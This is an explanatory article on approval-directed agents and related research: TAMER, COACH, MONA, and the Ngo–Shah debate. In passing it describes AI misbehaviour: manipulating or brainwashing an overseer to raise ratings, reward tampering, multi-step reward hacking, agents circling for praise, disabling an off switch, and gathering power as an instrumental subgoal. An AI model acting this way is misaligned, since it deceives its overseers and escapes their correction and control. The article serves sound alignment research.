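# Approval-directed agents: AI that chooses each action by predicting how an overseer would rate it

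## What is an approval-directed agent?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting how a particular person, its overseer, would rate that action. The rating is the overseer's approval. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their expected outcomes.

The original post, preserved on the explanatory website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur relies on predictions. These are predictions of Hugh's considered rating, which may differ from his first reaction.

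Arthur chooses each action based on Hugh's judgment as it stands before the action. An agent whose goal was to collect approval would have a reason to deceive or pressure Hugh, since either could raise the rating he eventually gives. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post that builds on an earlier discussion by Abram Demski, illustrates the difference with a plan to brainwash the human. He would rate the plan highly after being brainwashed, but he would rate it badly today. In practice, a learned model has to stand in for the human because a capable AI might evaluate billions of plans. The protection then depends on how well the model matches the person.

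This rule limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. A goal-directed chess program plays moves that win, whether or not anyone understands them. Arthur plays moves that Hugh would judge to be good, so the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed what Christiano calls "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Christiano argues that Hugh still has reason to use Arthur instead of acting for himself, because the Hugh in Arthur's prediction has advantages over the real one. The predicted Hugh can think about a decision for far longer than would be worthwhile in real life, with powerful computers and many assistants to help him. He can also judge very small decisions, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next, and a system that makes billions of those each second can end up much smarter than he is. The real Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once and use one of them to help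 supervise a more capable successor. Christiano was only "cautiously optimistic" that these advantages would make the agent as useful as a goal-directed one, and he listed the question among his three biggest concerns.

### Approval compared with reward

Most of the later work on the idea borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error. A policy is the rule by which the agent turns a situation into an action. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that scores that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run through the task:

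return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. It ranges from 0, where only the present step's reward counts, to 1, where later rewards count in full. The action value, written Q(s, a) in textbooks, is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Ordinary RL trains each action on all the rewards that follow it in the episode.

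Suppose an assistant receives an unclear request and can either guess at its meaning or ask a question first. Guessing gives a reward of 0.6 now and nothing later. Asking gives 0.2 now and 1 at the next step, when the assistant gets the answer right. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, asking returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so an ordinary RL agent would ask. With γ at 0, guessing has the higher return, 0.6 against 0.2. An agent that optimizes one step at a time therefore does badly on plain rewards, but it can do well on approval, because the overseer, Hugh, foresees that the question will lead to the right answer and rates asking higher.

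Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, implement this idea by taking a standard RL algorithm, replacing reward with approval, and setting the discount factor γ to 0. Unlike an action value, approval only has to rank the actions in a situation correctly, with higher numbers for the actions the overseer prefers. Their theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the best-rated action at each step to be the one with the highest true return. This assumption matters because an overseer who misjudges where an action leads will pass the error on to the agent.

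An overseer's rating of an action should already reflect what the overseer expects to follow from it, so adding ratings up over an episode would count the future twice. If Hugh rates one decisive reply at 0.9 and each of three rounds of needless questions at 0.5, a system that sums the ratings would choose the questions, 1.5 to 0.9. A similar problem already affects reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict the score a person would give and then supply rewards to an RL agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards tend to give a high reward to situations where a person expects good things later, even when nothing good has happened yet. This is a mistake in ordinary RL because training then adds the later rewards on top, but an approval-directed agent needs ratings that include those expectations. The same neural network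 could in principle serve as a reward model or as an approval predictor, the model that estimates how the overseer would rate an action, depending on whether the system adds its outputs together or compares them one step at a time.

### Four ways to answer an email

Suppose an approval-directed assistant called Arthur handles Hugh's email. A colleague asks to move Thursday's meeting to Tuesday, but Hugh has a private appointment on Tuesday morning. Arthur considers accepting, offering Tuesday afternoon, checking with Hugh, and leaving the message for later. It predicts the rating Hugh would give each action after some thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

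A goal-directed assistant aims at an outcome, such as maximizing Hugh's uninterrupted working hours over the coming year. It chooses a reply by predicting how that reply will affect his calendar months from now. A cold refusal might score well if cold refusals lead colleagues to stop proposing meetings. Hugh would object if he saw the draft, but under this goal his objection matters only if it affects his uninterrupted hours.

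An assistant that imitates Hugh takes the action he would tell it to take. If it learned from his sent mail, it would write roughly what he would have written, and it would also copy his habit of agreeing to times he later regrets. People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have produced, so the approval-directed assistant can send a reply Hugh would never have thought of, as long as he would approve of it when he read it.

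The last assistant infers what Hugh is trying to do in the short term. Another of Christiano's essays, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* on Arbital, gives a nearly identical example, in which the system learns that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone. An assistant like this then works out which reply serves those aims, without predicting Hugh's opinion of the reply. Christiano contrasts this "narrow" learner with an "ambitious" one that learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes and could keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. The ambitious learner is a goal-directed agent whose goal comes from observing Hugh.

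Given an ordinary scheduling request, all of these assistants except perhaps the goal-directed one would probably send much the same message. Christiano calls the approval-directed agent, the imitator and the narrow learner "act-based agents". All three work from the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done next to reach his later goals.

A short-term preference can take a long time to form, because "short-term" describes only what the preference is about. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, an online comment on the term, illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network proposes immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search through possible continuations of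 the game. An act-based agent aims at the human equivalent of this short-term preference on reflection.

Christiano admits that the category's boundary is vague. A person watching a chess program may want it to castle, keep its bishop, and win the game, and may also want the win to earn the research team respect and that respect to contribute to a fulfilling life. Each preference concerns a more distant outcome than the one before, and Christiano says he does not know where in this sequence the important differences between act-based and traditional agents begin.

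He is clearer about the shared weakness of act-based agents, which have only as much foresight as their user. He replies that the user's abilities need only stay fairly close to the AI's. He thinks a person could acceptably spend days evaluating a decision that the AI made in seconds, or delegate the evaluation to trusted people, as users of technology already do. That is plausible for a scheduling assistant. For a system that designs new materials or software, it assumes days of human study would be enough, which may turn out to be false.

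### From robot dogs to MONA

Engineers were training machines on human approval well before 2014. Early projects taught tricks to robotic and simulated dogs by "clicker training", an animal-training method in which a click stands for a reward. Another system, Cobot, ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to adapt to the rewards that users gave it.

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an agent learned Tetris from a person who watched it play and pressed buttons to mark good and bad moves. The agent fitted a simple linear model to these signals. For each legal move, it calculated how the board would change and used the model to predict the trainer's response, then played the move with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was taking each move's long-term implications into account.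 Twelve years later, Uesato and colleagues expressed the same reasoning as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

The Tetris agent cleared an average of about 66 lines by its third game. The best of the four autonomous learners in the comparison cleared 5 by that point, and the other three were still playing at random. Over thousands of games, however, those three learned from the game's own score to clear averages of between about 3,000 and 586,000 lines. Knox and Stone report their agent's peak at game three, so the comparison shows how quickly an agent can benefit from a person's foresight, but not how far human feedback could have taken it.

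Christiano's 2014 post applied the idea to safety rather than fast learning. TAMER predicts the feedback a trainer would give on the spot, while Arthur predicts a judgment that Hugh might need hours and a staff of assistants to reach. Arthur is also meant to eventually become more capable than Hugh. Christiano developed the proposal in essays in 2015 and 2016, including those on act-based agents and narrow value learning.

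Later experiments addressed the safety question. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published decoupled approval, which trains an agent on the rating of a separately sampled action so that the action it takes is not reinforced for corrupting its own rating. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes it as optimizing actions short-sightedly against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's post set out a similar conceptual target, which they formalized for experiments.

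Christiano hoped to build capable approval-directed agents through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which AI assistants help the overseer train each more capable successor. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* rejects that approach but still considers the underlying intuition worth keeping. It models the agent on a person who takes pride in being honest. When he considers a deceitful plan, imagining the disapproval of someone he admires puts him off it. The post offers no method for giving an AI this trait, as its author acknowledges.

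### What the designer can leave open

One attraction of approval-direction is that nobody has to write down a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for approaches that describe how to find out what is good instead of listing it. For example, an AI's values could be specified as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012) tried to make such a specification precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not think it was an adequate solution, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

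Indirect normativity is hard to apply to outcomes because someone, at least in principle, has to evaluate the whole future, including societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year after the first post, argues that evaluating an action requires far less. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think, but doesn't have to know where the diamond is. In general, Christiano says, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows and nothing more.

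"Everything the AI knows" may still be a great deal, and he leaves open whether people with AI assistants can keep up. He plans to start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together. This requires the early overseers to recognize which changes are improvements and to approve of handing over to better overseers. The designer also has to define the user and the process of reflection, since "what the user would approve of on reflection" means little without those definitions.

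The other attraction is that an approval-directed agent can correct early mistakes. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, because changing the goal would not serve the goal. Christiano also worries about locking in subtler mistakes, such as a faulty decision theory (the agent's account of how to choose under uncertainty), bad starting probabilities, or an odd attitude towards infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent also needs initial answers to these questions, but it has no incentive to keep them. When a situation exposes a flaw, the agent does what the overseer would approve of, which can include fixing the flaw.

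Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose Hugh has firmly told Arthur to turn off, but Arthur calculates that Hugh would be better served if it kept running. If Hugh would rate shutting down above continuing, Arthur shuts down. Hugh also decides whether Arthur remains approval-directed, by approving or disapproving of changes to its decision procedure. Arbital's text of the later essay concedes that this does not explain how a reasoner should doubt itself, and that the design leaves that problem to the overseer. Hugh could also make a bad change permanent, because Arthur may replace its own reasoning process, or even its overseer, if Hugh approves. If he approves a replacement in haste, he may have no say over the next one.

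## How would it rate actions and pick one?

An approval-directed agent chooses its actions by a rule that fits on one line:

chosen action = argmaxₐ E[approval(s, a)]

The letter s stands for the current situation and a for an action available in it. Approval(s, a) is the rating Hugh would give that action after thinking about it. Arthur usually doesn't know this rating for certain, so it uses the expected value E, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected rating.

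In the email example, suppose Arthur thinks there is an 80% chance that Hugh would rate offering Tuesday afternoon at 0.9, and a 20% chance that he would rate it at 0.3 because he keeps that afternoon for writing. The offer's expected rating is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If Arthur is certain that Hugh would rate checking with him first at 0.7, Arthur makes the offer. If the two ratings for the offer were equally likely, its expected rating would fall to 0.6 and Arthur would check first.

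Uesato and colleagues define an "approval-optimal" policy in much the same way, as one that maximizes expected approval in each situation separately. Such a policy never takes a lower-rated action in one situation to get higher ratings in another.

### Three ways to build the predictor

The formula requires Arthur to predict approval, which is the hard part. In the original post on Arbital, Christiano imagines a black box that makes the predictions and considers three versions of it, starting with the easiest to use.

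The first box answers questions in ordinary language by assigning a probability to any sentence. The designer asks it how Hugh would rate action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program repeats the question for each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The designer can get a stronger overseer just by describing one in the question. Christiano suggests a few hours because that is close to ordinary life and fairly easy to predict, whereas very long reflection could lead Hugh to odd conclusions. Language models now accept such questions, although their answers may not match what Hugh would decide.

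The second box accepts only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". A designer who wants to ask it about Hugh's approval must first define Hugh and his process of reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had attempted such definitions in his work on indirect normativity. He was "pretty hesitant" about them, but was somewhat encouraged that he could make progress in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between the two boxes, with some human concepts but not others.

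The third box knows nothing about Hugh except what it learns from examples. It sees some actions with their ratings and predicts the ratings of new ones. Christiano describes the following loop:

1. Arthur maintains a probabilistic model of what it will observe and of how Hugh would rate each action at each time step.
2. At step T, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval according to the model.
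3. The clock moves to T + 1, and Arthur records what its sensors detect.
4. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time step, including an action that Arthur did not take.
5. Arthur updates its model and returns to step 2.

Hugh's ratings can arrive long after the action. Suppose Arthur declines an invitation on Monday, and on Friday Hugh finds out that it came from an important client. He then rates declining 0.2 and asking him first 0.9. Arthur learns from these ratings, so it can better predict how Hugh would rate its options when the next invitation arrives.

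If Arthur is clever enough, it will eventually learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh later types in. Christiano says Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate these entries. He contrasts it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its total future reward and so has a reason to influence the person who supplies it. He also notes that what Hugh enters later depends partly on what Arthur does now, so an action could affect its own rating. He considered the loop promising but wouldn't have used it in a high-stakes situation.

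A simple version of this approach was already practical in 2014. Christiano had recently written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, and the rule performed only moderately well. He points out that he could instead have labeled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to pick a method or to decide when to ask him for more labels.

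Labels are a problem for broader tasks because there is much more data about which actions lead to which results than about which actions a user approves of, and because the labels have to come from real people. In his later essay on Arbital, Christiano prefers to learn approval from examples, but he accepts that this limits how much reflection can go into a rating. Arthur would learn from ratings that people reached in perhaps a week of work with existing AI assistants, rather than predict what Hugh would conclude after unlimited time.

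### How Hugh should rate a risky action

Arthur's behavior also depends on how Hugh turns his opinions into numbers. Christiano's basic rule is that Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In a simple setting, Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. That would be enough if Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, since Arthur would then do exactly what Hugh would have told it to. When Arthur is unsure, the sizes of the ratings matter too.

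Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that turns out better and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save some time.

Christiano suggests two ways to fix this and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to give ratings that reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a safe crossing scores 1, a detour scores 0.999 and a collapse scores 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. These ratings treat a collapse as 1,000 times as bad as the delay. If the chance of collapse were only one in 10,000, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.9999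 and Arthur would cross.

In both sets of ratings, crossing scores higher than the detour if the bridge will hold and lower if it will collapse. The two sets lead to different choices because Arthur has to average over the two possibilities. Uesato and colleagues require only that the ratings put the actions in the correct order. That is enough for an agent that knows its situation, but it can fail for an agent that knows less than its overseer.

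The other fix is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. He would then give a low rating to crossing a doubtful bridge even if the bridge held. This is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

Christiano also suggests that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give his highest rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

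### Why the agent doesn't add ratings up

An agent that chooses the best-rated action at each step can behave differently from one that maximizes total approval over time. Suppose action A earns a rating of 0.7 now and leads to a situation where the best action earns 0.5. Action B earns 0.4 now and leads to a situation where the best action earns 1.0. With the discount factor γ at 0, the agent compares 0.7 with 0.4 and takes A. With γ at 1, it compares totals of 1.2 and 1.4 and takes B. The choice switches at γ = 0.6, where both totals equal 1.0.

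Action B might be double-booking Hugh's Thursday, which would let Arthur earn a perfect rating later by fixing the conflict. Hugh already takes that fix into account when he rates B 0.4, and he still prefers A. An agent that adds up his ratings would create problems to get credit for solving them.

Experiments with real human ratings produced a similar failure. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used data from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. The researchers fitted a model to each person's ratings, then trained a reinforcement learning agent on each model at discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit. At 0.99, 18 of the models led to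 the same result.

This happens because people tend to praise more than they criticize. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose Tetris agents barely cleared a line. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise, so an agent that adds up ratings scores higher by going in circles that earn slightly more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were circling.

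These trainers had worked with an agent that looked only one step ahead, and they might have rated a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents in real time in a small maze, with 7 to 10 people at each of five discount factors. The agents again did worse as the discount factor γ rose, even though many of the people training the most far-sighted agents gave mostly negative ratings.

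The problem largely disappeared when reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode. Agents then generally performed well with any γ below 1. Far-sighted agents also coped better when the maze changed, because they could learn where the goal was instead of memorizing each step. Setting γ to 0 gives up this advantage and forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent. The designer of an approval-directed agent accepts these drawbacks so that Hugh's judgment of each action determines what the agent does.

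### What people mean by a rating

Setting γ = 0 makes sense if people rate an action together with everything likely to follow from it. Researchers have spent many years testing whether people do this.

Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, the method behind the early Tetris agent, assumed that they do. Their 2009 paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, adds that the agent doesn't learn from silence, since a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that good behavior earns less praise over time, but had not tested this.

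MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested a closely related idea with a virtual dog. Online participants rated each of the dog's steps from −50 to 50 to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. For the first two rounds, one group saw the dog cross the forbidden area, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, every group saw the roundabout route. Its first step received an average rating of 9.8 from the group that had seen the dog cross the forbidden area, −18.3 from the group that had seen the roundabout route, and −10.8 from the group that had seen the best route. Individual ratings varied widely, but the first group differed significantly from the other two.

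The participants were apparently judging whether the dog had improved. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a rating as an "advantage", meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return from taking the action and then continuing with the learner's current policy, and V is the expected return from following that policy throughout. As the learner adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer can gradually stop praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses each rating to make the action more or less likely, without predicting ratings. TAMER would treat the fading praise as a sign that the action had become worse. In an experiment on a physical robot, this could make the robot unlearn the behavior.

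An approval predictor could make the same mistake. V is the same for every action in a given situation, so subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest rating. But V rises as the learner improves. If the predictor combines ratings from different stages of training, it may rate a mediocre early action above a good later one. Giving more weight to recent ratings, as Knox and Stone recommend, would reduce the problem. Hugh could also avoid it by rating each action against the alternatives available at the time, without considering Arthur's past performance.

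Learning directly from the ratings also has difficulties. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH, an algorithm that learns from human feedback, can behave suboptimally when trainers give feedback about rewards, the policy, or advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three types of feedback.

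### Preferences as judgments of decisions

Later work turned from ratings of single actions to comparisons, in which a person sees two short stretches of behavior and chooses the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, uses these comparisons. Researchers usually assume that people choose the stretch with the higher total reward.

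*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far because the second has already lost points for the scrape, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

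Knox and colleagues propose that people compare stretches of behavior by how far each departs from the best possible decisions. They also use the term advantage, but they measure each action against the best one available instead of against the learner's current behavior, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. In the earlier example of the unclear request, asking has a return of 1.1 and guessing has a return of 0.6, so their advantages are 0 and −0.5. In a grid-world driving task, Knox and colleagues found that this model predicted people's preferences better than total reward did and produced agents whose behavior better matched what people wanted.

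The model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely in areas they know little about. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than how it turned out, so a winning lottery ticket would still count as a bad purchase. This resembles Christiano's advice to rate the bridge crossing by what Arthur knew beforehand. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

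If people's preferences do reflect advantage, engineers who fit a "reward model" to them are learning something close to approval. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can then take the action with the highest score without planning ahead. If the scores were perfect, an agent that added them up over time would also choose the best action, because the best action in every situation scores 0. For example, when the ratings of A and B are rescaled this way, A earns 0 and B earns −0.3. The best next action after either one earns 0, so the agent takes A at any value of γ.

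Learned scores contain errors, however. If the scores in a loop of actions add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that uses the total may repeat the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict the better method from the loop totals and whether the task should end.

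Knox and colleagues also used this idea to explain how developers trained early chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developers treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0, even though a conversation continues after the reply. Knox and colleagues call this an "unexplained decision" if the scores are rewards, but it is the right choice if the scores represent advantage, because each score then already reflects where the reply is likely to lead. On this reading, those chatbots learned to choose replies in roughly the way an approval-directed agent chooses actions, although their raters compared replies quickly, whereas Christiano had in mind hours of thought.

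More recent work suggests that the meaning of a rating depends partly on how researchers collect it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to judge by total reward or by quality of decisions. Showing people the relevant calculations brought their answers close to whichever standard the researchers chose, but this requires the true rewards, which designers don't know in practice. Training people in one standard also worked well, but in a follow-up, training in one of the two standards didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases.

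Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from this and other recent research that ratings are more like survey answers than measurements of a fixed preference. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers, sometimes against their own judgment, because they believed the answers would train an AI. Hugh knows his ratings train Arthur, so he might rate an action lower than he thinks it deserves to discourage Arthur from repeating it. Arthur would then learn to predict the exaggerated rating, unless its designer had asked Hugh for his honest opinion.

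## Does it end up pursuing long-run goals anyway?

An approval-directed agent chooses one action at a time, but so does anyone carrying out a long plan. The suspicion that the agent is really goal-directed combines three claims: that training on approval rewards long-run planning, that the trained system does plan, and that the approval predictor contains a planner, whatever rule the agent uses to pick its actions. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, training might reward planning and still produce a system that earns the same ratings by habit, without planning.

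Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several researchers' doubts about whether such agents would avoid pursuing long-run goals. The simplest is that an agent that maximizes approval still takes whichever action gets the highest score.

### Turning approval into reward

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training on approval doesn't by itself prevent dangerous long-run planning. Part of his argument is a formula that converts approval ratings into rewards for ordinary RL. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows. The reward is then:

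R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ·E[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)]

The term after the minus sign is the highest rating available in the next situation, averaged over the situations that might follow and multiplied by the discount factor γ. The formula subtracts it because an ordinary RL agent will collect that amount later anyway.

The Bellman equation, a standard result in RL, shows why this works. It sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation:

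Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

To find the action values for Ngo's reward, put M in place of Q. The right-hand side becomes:

M(s, a) − γ·E[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)] + γ·E[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)]

The last two terms cancel and leave M(s, a), so M satisfies the equation. If γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, M is the only bounded solution, so it must be the action value Q. An agent trained one step at a time on approval takes the action with the highest M, so it takes the same action as an ordinary RL agent trained on R, which takes the action with the highest Q.

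Suppose Arthur manages a calendar that either is in order or contains a conflict, and γ is 0.9. The last column below gives the return from taking an action once and acting well afterwards.

| Calendar now | Action | Calendar next | Approval M | Reward R | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Keep it in order | In order | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| In order | Double-book | Conflict | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
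| Conflict | Fix it | In order | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Conflict | Ignore it | Conflict | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Double-booking has a reward of 0.4 − 0.9 × 1.0 = −0.5, because fixing the conflict at the next step would get a rating of 1.0. If Arthur double-books, fixes the conflict and then keeps the calendar in order, his return is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.4. If he keeps the calendar in order throughout, he gets a reward of 0.06 at every step, and his return is 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.6. Every return matches the approval rating in its row, so both kinds of agent keep the calendar in order.

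Ngo also converts in the other direction, from reward to approval. Suppose a chess program earns a reward of 1 for winning. An overseer with perfect knowledge could instead rate each move by the chance of winning after it. Looking many moves ahead helps a program trained on wins, and it also helps one trained on these ratings, because it is a good way to find the highest-rated move. Ngo concludes that myopic optimization, which trains each action only on its own score, need not produce myopic cognition, which is reasoning that ignores long-run consequences.

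The equivalence applies only to the best possible policy. Ngo points out that, in practice, ordinary RL would do worse on the converted rewards, because the agent would have to work out which earlier actions deserved credit for later rewards. The overseer already did that work when rating the actions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why anyone would convert the ratings and undo that work. A designer who has the approval ratings can train a model to predict them directly.

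One reply to Ngo was that the equivalence also holds for agents with no long-run goals. Suppose a computer assigns each action a random number, and an agent always takes the action with the highest number. Ngo's formula gives a reward function that this agent maximizes, but nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist shutdown. The danger therefore has to come from how the overseer arrives at the ratings.

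The conversion also needs rewards that depend on the action itself. Suppose two emails would both move a meeting to Tuesday, but one of them contains a lie. A reward based only on the resulting calendar would be the same for both, but Hugh can rate the dishonest one lower. Many worrying examples of goal-directed AI involve rewards for outcomes alone, and such rewards can't reproduce every pattern of approval.

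### What training rewards and what the system learns

Under myopic optimization, an action gets no credit from later ratings. If Arthur sends an email on Monday that leads to a highly rated action on Thursday, Thursday's rating doesn't make him more likely to send such an email again. Training still rewards planning, but only where the plan improves the overseer's rating of the present action. For example, if Hugh rates the email by how his colleague will probably respond, Arthur does better if he can predict that response, or at least Hugh's forecast of it.

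Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training needn't lead to myopic cognition. He didn't think it particularly likely to do so in generally intelligent systems, and he didn't count myopic cognition as a major benefit of the method. He defended the incentive that the training gives. Nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on one action, so either the agent or a person has to predict which actions will have good long-term effects. Ordinary RL leaves this prediction to the agent, which may not select the actions that people would consider good. Training on approval leaves it to a person, possibly with the agent's help. Shah's main argument was that small mistakes in approval are less likely to encourage catastrophe than small mistakes in reward.

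He used the example of an agent that learned to drive a boat in circles because a racing game's automatic score rewarded doing so. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented it too, but he thought people were better at giving approval than rewards, and cited the COACH research on human feedback. Ngo found this plausible for tasks where the overseer already knows what the agent should do, but doubted it would hold for agents that discover new strategies.

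Neither of them could tell from the training method alone whether a particular system would plan. Imagine two versions of Arthur that earn identical ratings throughout training. One predicts how Hugh would rate each possible reply and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. The other aims to keep Hugh's calendar clear and sends whatever reply does that. They'll behave differently if Hugh decides he wants a busier week, or if he tells Arthur to stop handling his email. Unless cases like these occur in training, the ratings don't favor either version.

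Evan Hubinger gave a similar example. A system that imitates another agent will copy that agent's odd habits, while a system that pursues the same reward as the agent will drop them. Hubinger suggested that an agent thinks myopically if its goal concerns only its own output. He saw this as a way to avoid AI that behaves well in training to serve some later purpose, and he thought an agent could do well at long-run tasks by trying to match what a capable overseer would do. Another participant in the discussion asked why training would favor this kind of agent over one that had adopted the overseer's goal as its own. Ngo thought the connection between myopic training and any particular way of thinking was speculative.

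Christiano recognized part of this problem in 2014. In the original post on Arbital, he imagined a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects them by their behavior, leaving the designer no control over what goes on inside them. An agent that maximized approval in the test cases might not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it. Christiano noted that giving an AI any other particular goal raises the same difficulty. He thought such a search was an unlikely way to build a whole agent, but a more likely way to build its components. Modern RL adjusts a neural network according to how well its outputs score, so the designer has similarly little control over what the network learns.

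MONA has the same limit. It removes the incentive that ordinary RL gives for multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high score through behavior the designers didn't want. But a model could still hack its reward over several steps for another reason, such as a character its developers gave it in another part of training.

### Berries and power

An agent that only follows ratings might still acquire power if the ratings favor doing so. In Ngo's example, an agent that gets more reward for collecting more berries has a reason to acquire land and tools and to stop anyone from switching it off, because these help it collect more. Researchers call such aims "convergent instrumental subgoals" because they help with almost any goal. Suppose an overseer instead approves of actions to the extent that he expects them to lead to more berries. If his expectations are correct,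 Ngo says, an agent trained on his approval will learn the same subgoals.

Shah answered that if an overseer saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries, the overseer would disapprove and the agent would stop. Ngo replied that a person giving rewards could penalize the attempt just as easily if they were equally able to notice it.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each of them means by approval. An overseer who counts only expected berries would rate disabling the off switch highly. Hugh, as Christiano describes him, judges the action as a whole, so he would rate it low if he understood what it did. Less obvious steps toward power are harder to judge. Hugh might approve of a second field, then a bank account for buying equipment, then permission to hire workers, because each one helps with the berries.

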